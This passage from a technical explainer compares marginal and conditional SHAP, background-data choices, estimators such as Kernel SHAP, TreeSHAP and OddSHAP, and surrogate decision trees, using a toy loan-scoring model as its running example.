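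| Income, home | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Payments, home | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only in the two rows where home ownership is known and income is not. Suppose we know only that the applicant owns a home. The marginal version draws income and payment history from the whole population, so the average output stays at 0.40. The conditional version draws them from home owners, who all have a steady income, so the average rises to 0.65.

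For marginal SHAP, steady income adds 0.25 if it arrives before payment history and 0.35 if it arrives after, which averages to 0.30. For conditional SHAP, income adds nothing once home ownership is known, because the one implies the other. Its attribution is therefore

(1/3 × 0.25) + (1/6 × 0.35) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) ≈ 0.14

Home ownership gets the same amount by the same calculation.

| Version | Baseline | Steady income | No missed payments | Home owner | Total |
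|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

All three rows show exact Shapley values. But marginal SHAP ranks income first, while conditional SHAP ranks payment history first and assigns more than a quarter of the total to a feature that is not in the formula.

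If the lender had used the altered formula, with home ownership in place of income, marginal SHAP would give 0.30 to home ownership and nothing to income, whereas the conditional attributions would not change. So the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends partly on whether we want the explanation to distinguish between two models that treat every real applicant identically.

### The dispute over missing features

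The disagreement goes back to the 2017 paper. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations. These are difficult to compute, so they assume that the features are independent, which makes the conditional version equal to the marginal one. Real features are rarely independent, so the paper's general-purpose software usually estimates a different quantity from the one Lundberg and Lee define.

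Two groups tried to correct this. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accepted the definition and tried to replace the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP as Aas and colleagues had.

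Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP using an even simpler model than the lender's. Its output is just x1, and a second feature, x2, always equals x1 in the data. Both are 1 in half of the cases and 0 otherwise. For a case with both features at 1, conditional SHAP gives x2 an attribution of 0.25, half of the total, although the model ignores it. Shapley's rule gives nothing to a "dummy" player, one who contributes nothing. The attribution to x2 doesn't technically violate this, because x2 does contribute to the conditional value function. But a user who reads an attribution as a fact about the model will wrongly conclude that the model uses x2.

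Their argument for the marginal version is causal. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number somebody enters into the program. Real income may affect whether a person owns a home, but changing the income entry does not change the home-ownership entry. To find out how an entry affects the output, we should therefore set it by hand and let the other entries vary as they normally do, which is what the marginal version does. This requires no knowledge of what causes what among real applicants.

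Janzing and colleagues' argument is stronger than their experiments. They tested marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models and found smaller errors for marginal SHAP. But they took the correct attribution to be the feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value for a linear model. A supporter of conditional SHAP would reject that standard.

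Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional SHAP can give every feature the same attribution on small datasets. Suppose no other applicant in the training data has exactly the same income, age or debt as ours. Any one of these values then identifies the applicant, so the feature that comes first is assigned the whole gap and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over the orderings gives them all equal attributions, whatever the model.

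They demonstrated this on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, using a linear model that gave nonzero weight to only three. Conditional SHAP also credited the seven unused features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to make the values unique, all ten features received identical attributions. Averaging over patients with similar rather than identical values reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

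Conditional attributions can even have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the cases (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. Raising y always raises the output, yet y gets an attribution of about −8 in (1,1) and about +16 in (1,0). This happens because y = 1 often occurs with x = 0 in these data, so learning that y is 1 lowers the expected output.

Aas and colleagues argue for conditional SHAP because independent features are very rare in observational data, and they warn that an explanation that assumes independence may be very wrong. They want v(S) to be as close as possible to the prediction when we know only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the best such guess, as measured by average squared error. If we know only that an applicant owns a home, we should expect a score of 0.65. The marginal figure of 0.40 leaves out what we can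 infer from home ownership about the applicant's other features.

On this view, it is right to credit home ownership because it carries information about the score, even though the formula doesn't use it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses the conditional version, cites Jethani and colleagues, who describe these attributions as measuring how the model depends on the information a feature carries, rather than how the feature appears in the formula.

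Marginal SHAP also has to run the model on inputs that could not occur. For our applicant, four of the eight coalitions contain either income or home ownership without the other. In each of them, half of the background cases produce a person with a steady income and no home, or a home and no steady income. The loan formula gives sensible scores to such people, but a complicated model might give them almost any score because its training data would have included no similar cases. Marginal attributions may then reflect how the model behaves on inputs that no real applicant would have.

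Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both marginal and conditional SHAP are legitimate. They recommend marginal SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP for using a model to learn about the world.

They tested the first recommendation with a model that predicts defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then followed each ranking and set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost inevitable because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log-odds that results from setting it to its average. Still, a refused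 applicant might reasonably want to know the effect of such changes, and some applicants who relied on conditional SHAP would have changed features that the lender ignores.

For the second recommendation, Chen and colleagues used gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a group of correlated genes and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. However, they found that applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, a linear model that tends to keep correlated genes together, also spreads the credit. A biologist may therefore be better off training a different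 model than switching to conditional SHAP.

The most awkward cases are when both purposes matter, such as in an audit for discrimination. Suppose a lender must not use sex as a feature, and complies. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional SHAP may still give sex a large attribution and lead an auditor to believe the model uses it. Chen and colleagues consider the same behaviour useful, because it can reveal that the permitted features act as a proxy for sex.

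Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In one example, a model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index, but when it was added to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and lowered the importance of the others. An auditor who knows which version of SHAP produced the numbers can learn something from either version. An auditor who does not know may confuse direct use of a feature with correlation, and the two may call for different remedies.

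Chen and colleagues seem broadly right to recommend different versions for different aims. The marginal version is better for explaining how a black box uses its inputs, because the conditional version cannot distinguish a feature that the model uses from a perfect substitute that the model ignores. However, the marginal version, like LIME, draws some of its evidence from invented cases.

Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing between the two versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition intended to unify them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes into account that a change in one feature may cause a change in another. If a steady income helped people to keep up their payments, for example, a causal Shapley value would credit income with that indirect effect as well as its direct one. But the user has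 to know or assume how the features affect one another.

Recent papers disagree on which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, consider the marginal version more widely used, because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. Software defaults support their view. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of common tools such as TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values for tree models, use the marginal version by default.

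### Choosing the background data

A user who has chosen marginal SHAP still has to choose the background data. This choice matters most to people who have been refused. For example, an applicant with a steady income, a home and some missed payments scores 0.40 and does not get the loan. Home ownership gets a SHAP value of 0 against any background, because the formula ignores it.

| Background | Baseline | Steady income | Missed payments | Total |
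|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.90 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| The applicant at (0,0,0) | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

The applicant's score is exactly the population average, so there is no gap to explain when the comparison is with the whole population. The two features' contributions cancel out, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the lender said no. Missed payments account for the entire shortfall relative to approved applicants, but for none of the difference from the applicant at (0,0,0), who has missed payments too.

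A feature gets zero attribution whenever it has the same value in the reference case as in the case being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this to limit the explanation of a refused loan to things the applicant can change. The applicant can get a high-school diploma but cannot become younger, so the reference should have the same age as the applicant and differ only in changeable features. A lender could also abuse this by choosing a reference that shares the applicant's value for an embarrassing feature, which would keep that feature out of the explanation.

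In other fields, the usual references include a row of zeros, the average of every feature, a random sample of the training data and, for photographs, a blurred copy of the image. Averaging every feature may produce a reference that matches no real person. In the loan model, the average would have a value of one half for steady income, but a real applicant either has a steady income or doesn't.

When several features are missing, one can copy all their values from the same background case, which preserves the relations among them, or draw each value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two yes/no features that are always equal, each 1 half of the time, and a model that multiplies them. Copying both values from the same case gives a baseline of 0.50. Drawing them separately gives 0.25, because both are then 1 only a quarter of the time. The amount to explain for a case at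 (1,1) therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the model and the background records are unchanged.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report the value function and the reference. A lender, for example, would write "compared with applicants we approved" alongside the numbers, which takes little effort and would remove much of the ambiguity in the table above.

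### From local values to global importance

Many users of SHAP want to know which features matter to the model overall. They compute SHAP values for many cases, drop the signs and average the results for each feature. Dropping the signs is necessary because positive and negative values otherwise cancel, as the loan model shows for marginal SHAP:

| Applicant | Score | Steady income | No missed payments | Home owner |
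|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without signs | – | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

A bar chart of the last row would correctly show that income matters most to this model and home ownership not at all. It would not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, or how income and payment history interact. The attribution for payment history is 0.20 in size for people with a steady income and 0.10 for people without, so the average of 0.15 describes neither group.

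A feature that strongly affects only a few applicants can have very low global importance. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes the usual global value as a sum of local values weighted by the distribution of the data. For example, a feature with an attribution of 0.50 for one applicant in a hundred and 0 for everyone else has a global importance of only 0.005.

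A summary plot keeps more detail. It has a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every case. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. In the loan model, the dots for payment history would fall at −0.20, −0.10, +0.10 and +0.20, with one colour on each side of zero. A reader could see that a clean record always helps, but helps some people more than others. The plot would not show that the amount it helps depends on steady income, because each row displays only one feature's values.

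Global importance also depends on the choice of value function. If we repeat the calculation with conditional SHAP, payment history comes first at 0.15, while income and home ownership tie at about 0.13. A bar chart labelled only "SHAP importance" could therefore put either income or payment history at the top. Error bars would not resolve this ambiguity, and they are hard to obtain for conditional importance. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that neither of two packages that compute it provides confidence intervals with established guarantees.

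Scientists often then discard the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this is not safe for marginal SHAP. They built a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because marginal SHAP also evaluates the model off the ring, where they could choose outputs that made the contributions cancel. They found these outputs with an optimisation program, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

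Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the cases cover every combination of feature values and not only the realistic ones. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all these combinations, the model does not depend on that feature for any of them. A small average SHAP value over the shuffled data likewise guarantees that removing the feature has only a small effect. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, the most popular method of approximating SHAP values, even where the approximation is poor.

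The guarantee does not work in the other direction, because a feature can be important in the shuffled data and still be unnecessary for scoring real applicants. Suppose the lender's model averaged the original formula and the altered one, so that it used both income and home ownership. Home ownership would then have substantial importance in the shuffled data, but the lender could still replace it with income everywhere in the formula without changing any real applicant's score.

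## How are SHAP values computed in practice?

Exact SHAP values require a value for every coalition of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The loan model's three features form eight coalitions, but 20 features form about a million and 30 about a billion. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on every background case for each coalition. With 100 background cases and a model that takes a thousandth of a second per run, one exact explanation would take 29 hours for 20 features and more than three years for 30. Software therefore either estimates the values from a sample of coalitions or uses a shortcut that works for only one kind of model.

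### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value directly, but averages over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. One pass through 30 features needs 31 coalition values, compared with about a billion for the exact calculation.

For the loan applicant, steady income's contribution under marginal SHAP is 0.25 or 0.35, depending on the order in which features are added, so any single order misses the true value of 0.30 by 0.05. Averaging over 100 random orders reduces the typical error to 0.005. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

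In this example, running an order forwards and then backwards removes the error. Income then comes before payment history once and after it once, so the average is exactly 0.30. With more features and more complicated interactions, some error usually remains.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee found that the weighted regression in LIME returns Shapley values if we change the weights and drop the complexity penalty. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. Each row of ones and zeros now stands for a coalition, the output to fit is the coalition's value, and the coefficients are the attributions. If there are M features, a coalition of s features gets the weight

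π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The table compares these weights with LIME's for M = 4.

| Known features (s) | Number of coalitions | Kernel SHAP weight of each | LIME weight of each, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

LIME gives a coalition less weight the more features it is missing. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, because they show most directly how a feature affects the prediction on its own and how the prediction changes without it.

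The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must fit both exactly. The intercept must therefore equal the baseline, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal the prediction. This is how Kernel SHAP guarantees efficiency. Software can impose both conditions as constraints on the regression to avoid calculating with infinite weights.

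We can check this on the loan model with the reference (0,0,0). Income alone raises the score by 0.30 and payment history alone raises it by 0.10, but the two coefficients must add up to 0.80. Because the two single-feature coalitions have equal weights, the regression splits the remaining 0.40 equally. This gives 0.50 for income and 0.30 for payment history, the exact Shapley values. LIME at σ = 1 gave 0.59 and 0.39, which add up to 0.98, more than the 0.80 difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

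When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP samples them with probability proportional to their weights. Each sampled coalition helps estimate all the attributions at once. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Across 200 repeated runs, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations to reach a given accuracy than a method that sampled separately for each feature.

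*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two commonly used refinements. Paired sampling adds the complement of each coalition drawn, which is the coalition of all the other features. Sampling without replacement avoids evaluating the same coalition twice, and the SHAP library evaluates every coalition of a given size if the limit on evaluations allows.

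Leverage SHAP changes Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities so that coalitions of every size are drawn equally often. With 30 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of size 1 nearly eight times as often as coalitions of size 15. Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP. The number of evaluations it needs provably grows only slightly faster than the number of features, although the guaranteed accuracy depends on how well a linear formula fits the coalition values.

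### Shortcuts for linear models and neural networks

A linear model needs no sampling. If the model is f(x) = b + Σ w_i x_i, the marginal SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − mean of x_i)

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP. They give the baseline as b, which is wrong unless the weighted feature means sum to zero. Efficiency requires the baseline to be the average prediction, b + Σ w_i × (mean of x_i). Suppose a lender's score is 0.10 + 0.50 x1, where x1 is 1 for applicants with a steady income and 0 for the rest, and half of all applicants have one. An applicant with a steady income scores 0.60, and the attribution for income is 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.25. Adding this to the average score of 0.35 gives the correct 0.60, while adding it to b gives only 0.35.

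For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which treats the network as a chain of simple components whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. For each component, it divides an input's attribution by the difference between that input and its average, which gives a multiplier similar to a slope. Deep SHAP then takes the product of the multipliers along each path from a feature to the output and adds up these products, as in the chain rule. This is fast but approximate, because the Shapley values of a whole network do not generally follow from those of its parts.

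### TreeSHAP

For random forests and boosted trees, which are among the most common black boxes for tabular data, TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values quickly by following all the coalitions down a tree at the same time. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

1. All coalitions start together at the root.
2. At each split, coalitions that include the feature follow the applicant's branch. Coalitions without it go down both branches, in proportion to the training cases that took each one.
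3. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each coalition size, because Shapley's formula weights coalitions by size. If the tree splits on the same feature again, the algorithm undoes the earlier entry so that the feature counts only once.
4. At each leaf, it calculates how much knowing each feature on the path changes the share that arrives there. It multiplies this change by the leaf's score and adds the result to the feature's attribution.

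The loan formula is equivalent to a tree that splits on income and then on missed payments, with a quarter of the training cases in each leaf. One leaf has a score of 0.90. Knowing that the applicant has a steady income raises the share on the branch leading to this leaf from 1/2 to 1, an increase of 1/2. At the next split, the share that continues to the leaf is 1 if we know the payment history and 1/2 if we do not. Shapley's formula weights these two possibilities equally, giving an average of 3/4. The leaf therefore adds 0.90 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.3375 to the attribution for income.

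| Leaf | Score | Added to income | Added to payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no missed payments | 0.90 | +0.3375 | +0.3375 |
| Steady income, missed payments | 0.40 | +0.0500 | −0.1500 |
| No steady income, no missed payments | 0.20 | −0.0750 | +0.0250 |
| No steady income, missed payments | 0.10 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The totals are the marginal SHAP values described earlier. For T trees with at most L leaves each, depth D and M features, the brute-force calculation takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, and TreeSHAP reduces this to T × L × D². With 100 features and trees of depth 10, 2^M is about 10^30 and D² is 100. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

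The same algorithm makes SHAP interaction values practical to calculate. These values separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. For the loan applicant, the marginal attributions of 0.30 for income and 0.20 for payment history become 0.25 and 0.15, with the remaining 0.10 attributed to the two together.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

When a feature is missing, the original TreeSHAP weights each branch by its share of the training cases. Its inventors intended this to estimate the conditional value function, but Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the estimate is not exact. In the loan tree, for example, if we know only that an applicant owns a home, the true conditional value is 0.65, but TreeSHAP gives 0.40 because the tree never splits on home ownership.

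The branch shares also make the explanation depend on the order of the splits. Suppose another lender approves only applicants who have both a steady income and a home. Among its applicants, 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the income and 10% have only the home. The output for an approved applicant is 1 and the average output is 0.40, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to 0.60.

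| Value function | Steady income | Home owner |
|---|---|---|
| Branch shares, tree splits on home first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Branch shares, tree splits on income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two trees make the same decision for every possible applicant, but their attributions are reversed. The problem disappears if the features are independent.

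*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) added a version that computes marginal SHAP. It compares the applicant with one background case at a time. If both would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows only that branch. If not, it follows both and records which case's value led down each. At each leaf, it calculates the Shapley weight from two counts: the number of features that sent the two cases down different branches, and the number of those for which the path followed the applicant's value. The algorithm then averages the results over R background cases, which takes time proportional to T × R × L. The paper's experiments used 200 background cases. By default, the SHAP library uses this version if the user supplies background cases and the branch shares otherwise.

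Both versions are exact for a sum of trees, but a boosted classifier usually sums its trees to get log-odds and then converts these to a probability. An attribution of 0.30 may therefore be in log-odds, and no fixed formula converts it into a share of the probability.

The marginal version can also approximately explain other outputs, including the model's error. Lundberg and colleagues used this to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began.

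### Which models allow exact computation?

TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For many other models, computer scientists have proved that computing exact SHAP values is intractable, meaning that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The average is the prediction minus the sum of the SHAP values, so it is easy to compute once the SHAP values are known. Conversely, they showed how to recover the SHAP values from a modest number of averages, each taken with slightly different feature probabilities.

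Computing SHAP values is therefore tractable for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees when features are independent. It is intractable for logistic regression, even though people usually consider that model interpretable, because the log-odds must be converted to a probability. The log-odds themselves are a linear formula, so Linear SHAP can explain them.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* extends the analysis to other value functions. The table summarises its results for features that may depend on one another.

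| Model | Single-reference and marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | polynomial time | intractable |
| Tree ensembles that return the majority class | intractable | intractable |
| Neural networks | intractable | intractable |

SHAP values are easy to compute exactly for a forest that averages its trees' scores, but hard for one that returns the class with the most votes. Shapley values are additive, so TreeSHAP can compute them for each tree separately and average the results. Under a majority vote, this doesn't work because each tree's effect on the output depends on how all the others vote.

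Exact SHAP values are easier to compute for some neural networks than for others. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) analyses binarized networks, whose weights and signals can each take only two values. Exact computation can be intractable even for shallow binarized networks, but it is efficient if the network is narrow and has few connections, however deep it is. These results describe the worst case as models grow. A neural network with ten features has only 1,024 coalitions, so its exact values can still be computed.

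### Newer estimators

For large neural networks, the practical question is how much accuracy a given number of evaluations can buy. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine sampling with a surrogate. Their method, RegressionMSR, evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a simpler function g, such as a set of boosted trees, to the results. It then relies on the identity

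φ_i(v) = φ_i(g) + φ_i(v − g)

A version of the tree shortcut can compute the first term exactly, so the method estimates only the second by sampling. If g fits v well, the differences between them are small, and so is the sampling error. To avoid bias, the method splits the sample into ten parts and corrects each surrogate using the part it was not trained on.

The table gives the average results on eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature. The last column is the square root of the squared error, which is easier to interpret.

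| Estimator | Relative squared error | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| RegressionMSR with trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Witter and colleagues report that the method's error is 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. These ratios compare squared errors, so the attributions are about 3.3 and 2.5 times closer to the true values. The gain is still substantial, since permutation sampling would need about 11 times as many evaluations to match it. With very few evaluations, the boosted trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP does better. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage on datasets with 30 or more features, where the black box was a random forest, which boosted trees should imitate easily.

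In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why paired sampling works so well. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part. For a coalition S, the odd part is half the difference between its value and its complement's, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, and the even part is half their sum. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that paired sampling lets a regression fit this part separately.

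For marginal SHAP on the loan applicant, the odd part is −0.25 with nothing known, 0.05 with only income known, −0.05 with only payment history known and 0.25 with both known. In the odd part, income adds 0.30 and payment history adds 0.20, whichever comes first. The interaction is in the even part, so running an order forwards and backwards gave the exact answer. Interactions among three features do not disappear from the odd part.

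Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions among an odd number of features, such as three or five, and includes them in the regression. They tested it with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths. The rows use different output scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Features | Black box | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
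|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | neural network | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| ViT16 (images) | 16 | neural network | 35 | 10 | 13 |
| Estate | 15 | boosted trees | 340 | 13 | 0.51 |
| Cancer | 30 | boosted trees | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | boosted trees | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CG60 | 60 | boosted trees | 25 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | boosted trees | 620 | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | boosted trees | 750,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 |

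OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 estimators in the benchmark, 1.50 against 2.62 for RegressionMSR. However, all six of its wins over RegressionMSR were on boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP already gives exact SHAP values. RegressionMSR was somewhat better on both neural networks, for which people do need an estimator. The tree results are still useful evidence, because exact values are hard to obtain without TreeSHAP when a model has so many features. But two neural networks with at most 16 features are too few to settle which method to use on a large network.

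OddSHAP falls back on the boosted trees alone when it has fewer than ten evaluations per feature. Its regression becomes slow when the number of evaluations is very large, unless the user limits the number of interactions.

### Sources of error

A user can measure the sampling error for one prediction by repeating the calculation with different random coalitions and seeing how much the attributions vary. This doesn't measure the error from the choice of background data if every run uses the same background cases. In the loan population, scores have a standard deviation of 0.31, so with 100 randomly chosen background cases the baseline has a standard error of about 0.03. That is six times the error in income's attribution from sampling 100 orders. TreeSHAP also has this background error, because it is exact only for the background cases it is given.

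Researchers may use global importance scores to study the world instead of a particular model, for example to learn how much income matters for repayment, but they have only a model trained on limited data. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that simply averaging the model's SHAP values does not give valid confidence intervals, because the model's errors bias the average and normally shrink too slowly as the dataset grows.

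Their remedy adds correction terms for errors in the estimated outcomes and in the estimated SHAP values. The mean absolute SHAP value needs another adjustment because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where standard theory does not apply. They replace the corner with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the dataset grows.

These intervals describe a feature's average importance for the true outcome. They don't measure the uncertainty in one applicant's attributions or show how a lender's fixed formula uses its inputs. They also require that any mix of two real people's feature values could occur in the population. The loan population doesn't meet this condition, because nobody in it has a steady income without owning a home.

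More data and more samples can reduce all of these errors, but the user still has to choose the value function, because Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP estimate Shapley values for whichever one they are given. This choice can affect the attributions far more than the choice of estimator. In tests by Witter and colleagues, Kernel SHAP's typical error was about 3%, while switching from marginal to conditional SHAP cuts the applicant's attribution for steady income by more than half, from 0.30 to 0.14.

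## How can a decision tree stand in for a black-box model?

A surrogate tree imitates a whole classifier instead of dividing one prediction among the features. It doesn't need a value function, because every input used to grow it has a value for every feature. But somebody still has to choose those inputs, and in the loan model that choice determines whether the tree splits on a feature the lender uses or one the lender ignores.

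### The basic recipe

1. Collect inputs, such as past applicants, or generate new ones.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output as the label.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts these labels.
4. Measure the tree's fidelity on fresh inputs.

Most software grows the tree greedily. An algorithm such as CART starts with all the inputs in one leaf, tries every possible split and keeps the one that leaves the labels within the two groups least mixed. It then splits each group in the same way and never revisits an earlier choice. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the chance that two inputs drawn at random from a group have different labels.

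The lender refuses three quarters of applicants, so a tree with no splits that always predicts "refuse" already has a fidelity of 75%. Splitting on steady income does not improve fidelity. The lender refuses everyone without a steady income but approves half of those with one, so either prediction for the second group is wrong half the time. However, the split reduces the average Gini impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, which is why algorithms choose splits by impurity rather than fidelity. A second split, on missed payments, brings the fidelity to 100%.

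| Tree | Fidelity on real applicants | Fidelity when each feature is drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| No splits | 75% | 75% |
| Income only | 75% | 75% |
| Income, then missed payments | 100% | 100% |
| Home ownership, then missed payments | 100% | 75% |

The tree in the last row is the earlier rule "approve home owners who have missed no payments", which matches every real decision but wrongly refuses an applicant with a steady income, no missed payments and no home. A greedy algorithm could easily produce this tree from past applicants, because splitting on home ownership reduces impurity exactly as much as splitting on income. Testing the tree on new applicants would not expose the mistake. If we instead generate inputs by drawing each feature separately, splitting on home ownership no longer reduces impurity, so the algorithm never splits on it first.

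These trees copy the lender's decision, but a tree needs a fourth leaf to copy the score exactly. Applicants without a steady income score 0.20 or 0.10 depending on their payment history.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) applies this method to a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. Since the labels come from the network, any disagreement is an error in the tree. The tree's yes/no tests may be too coarse to reproduce the network's classifications, or the limit on its size may be too strict.

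### TREPAN

A decision tree grown from a fixed dataset has less data for each split as it gets deeper. With 303 patients, each group in a balanced tree has only about 19 after four levels of splits, too few to choose the next split reliably. TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, avoids this by generating new inputs wherever a group has too few and labelling them with the neural network being explained. They call the network an oracle because it can label any input at any time.

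1. The network labels all the training examples, which start together in a single leaf.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
3. If too few training examples arrive at that leaf, TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy every split on the path to it, and the network labels them. In the experiments, each split rested on at least 1,000 inputs.
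4. TREPAN splits the leaf and checks whether each of the new leaves needs splitting again.
5. It stops when no leaf needs splitting or when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. After a split on income in the loan model, the value is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the leaf of applicants without a steady income and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the leaf of those with one. TREPAN would therefore expand the second leaf next. Conventional algorithms finish one branch before starting another. The order makes little difference to a full tree but matters when the user allows only a few splits.

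To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, subject to the splits on the path. It uses frequency counts for categorical features and a smoothed density for numeric ones. Like LIME, it could therefore show that the lender's model does not use home ownership.

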